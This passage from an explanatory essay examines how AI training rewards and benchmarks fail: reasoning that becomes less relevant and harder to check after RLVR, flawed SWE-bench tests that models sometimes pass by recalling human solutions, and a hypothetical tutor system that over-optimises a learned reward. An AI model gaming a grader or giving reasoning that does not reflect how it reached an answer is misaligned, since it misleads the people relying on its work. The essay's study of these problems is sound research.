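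Training made the answers more accurate. But in the main model, which had 3 billion parameters, it also made the reasoning matter less on 19 of the 40 tasks and harder to check on 17. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both mattering little and being hard to check, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. The reasoning reliably came to matter more and became easier to check only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

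Neither measure tests whether each step is logically valid, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones. Many of the puzzles apparently didn't need written reasoning. Still, the results show that verifying an answer doesn't verify the explanation that comes with it. This matters for discovery because a scientist who gets a surprising answer will want to know why it is true.

The problem was fairly easy to reduce. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked solutions from a stronger model before RLVR substantially improved both measures and raised accuracy. Adding either measure to the reward improved the reasoning with no loss of accuracy, so there was no real tradeoff between right answers and checkable reasoning in these experiments.

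### Mistakes in tests and answer keys

People write tests and answer keys, which can reject good work just as a rater can. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the full set.

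In one flawed problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one fault, but the tests also required fixes for two more. Engineers had already spent considerable effort removing such problems when they selected the 500.

Models could sometimes pass the flawed tests by remembering the human solution. One test required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A test this narrow rewards a model for reproducing the human solution and penalises equally good alternatives. Using such tests as a training reward would bring back the problem that Silver and Sutton associate with human raters.

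Such flaws are probably much rarer on easier problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) includes a small check of code changes that had failed the tests. The projects' maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one of 27 problems. OpenAI had chosen to audit the problems that were hardest for its model, and a faulty test can make a problem seem hard.

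OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% of those are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

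The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* had unreliable answer keys too. The researchers asked for numerical answers to avoid using a language model as judge, since it might wrongly decide that two forms of the same formula differ. For example, one question originally asked for a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, so they added specific values and asked for the resulting rate.

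GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have gotten several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had written those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers were right in every such case. With the original key, a model that reproduced the experts' errors would have scored higher than one that calculated correctly. The errors were found because Astra disagreed with the key, so if Astra and an expert made the same mistake, probably nobody would notice.

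### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A program can pass good tests and still be badly written. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI systems from 2024 and 2025, without telling them which changes came from AI. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI changes broke other code or failed to fix the fault, while others were merely poor in style. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human contributors usually have.

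*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition whose standard is whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and set the criteria for acceptance. Tests check whether the code works, and a language model applies the maintainers' rubric for qualities such as readability. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential.

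Lu and colleagues tried to avoid the errors OpenAI had found in older tests. Each task's author tried to pass the tests with a deliberately bad solution, and wrote a valid but unusual one to check whether the tests would wrongly reject it. For some tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and structure of each solution, so a different function name no longer causes a failure.

One task asked for a new function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved as requested, but the change failed the benchmark because someone might later alter where the function sends its text, which would split the warning. The objection is sensible, but it relies on a prediction about what future programmers will do. The benchmark measures something that ordinary tests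 miss, but its grades again depend on prejudgement.

In October 2026 Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which still grades a change by whether a maintainer would accept it. The leading models have improved quickly by this standard too. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks in the original version in June, and according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1% on version 2.0 by November. The difference in scores doesn't measure the improvement exactly, because the two versions are different tests, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists separately.

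### What comparisons leave out

Learning from preferences is also limited because a comparison records which of two answers is better but not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited comparisons from perfectly accurate raters can therefore leave a model far from the best it could be.

This example is adapted from theirs. A model has three approaches and can't tell three kinds of problems apart, so it has to use the same approach for all of them. The table gives the true value of the answer each approach produces.

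| Approach | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful, if it works well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Careful, if it works badly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The careful approach comes second on every problem whether it works well or badly, so a perfect rater would make the same comparisons in both cases. Standard RLHF in effect gives an approach one point for each rival it beats on each problem, so the quick approach wins with four points, ahead of the careful one with three and the specialised one with two. This is a mistake if the careful approach works well. A cleverer algorithm couldn't always choose correctly either, because the comparisons don't show whether the careful approach works well.

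The general theorem treats post-training as choosing among approaches the model has already learned. It assumes there are far more possible questions than the model can distinguish, so the model can't match each question with its best approach. For any such model and any method of learning from comparisons, some set of true values makes the result fall short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks come close to it.

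Less reliable raters could provide the missing information. On problem 1, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, they would prefer the quick answer to the careful one 52% of the time if the careful approach works well, and 71% of the time if it works badly. With enough comparisons, a developer could tell the two cases apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that real disagreement may not follow this formula, and they prove a similar limit for a different pattern of noise. Asking for some numerical scores as well is more dependable. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of approaches, and the shortfall then stays within a constant factor.

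A grader that imitates human raters may discourage a model from checking and revising its own work. Zhao and colleagues chose 50 reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one of which included backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the more direct answer in a large majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are right, but if training makes backtracking rarer, the model may fail on harder problems where it needs to catch its own mistakes. Research probably involves many such problems. RLVR avoids this bias because it rewards all correct answers equally.

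### Letting users choose and correct the measurements

Silver and Sutton recognise that no single measurement can capture everything users want. They suggest that a neural network could choose or combine measurements to fit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the choice of measurements. The system would learn mostly from the measurements, and occasional human feedback would keep them suited to the user's goal.

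Finding the right combination of measurements could take little human data. Ten reliable yes-or-no answers can identify the right one among 1,000 possible combinations if each answer rules out half of those left. Users can also rate their satisfaction numerically, which supplies the information that comparisons leave out. They give this feedback after experiencing the results, so they aren't prejudging them.

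But all 1,000 combinations may be wrong, and Silver and Sutton only sketch how the system would choose among them. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a post on a personal blog, objects that they don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. For example, a fitness plan might increase a user's steps but reduce their sleep. The user's feedback could settle that conflict, but only after the user noticed it and worked out the cause.

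The adjustable reward is also a learned grader, so a system could over-optimise it between corrections. A language tutor rewarded for exam results might drill a student on past papers. The student, pleased with the marks, would give good feedback until they tried to hold a real conversation and struggled. Silver and Sutton compare adjusting the reward to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They expect developers could often correct a bad reward step by step, but acknowledge "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

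The proposal works best when results arrive quickly. A cook can taste a cake the same day, but a drug trial takes years. If researchers give feedback every month, they have to judge whether the project looks promising before they know whether the drug works, which is prejudgement again. Waiting for the result avoids this, but the system may spend years pursuing the wrong measurement before anyone corrects it.
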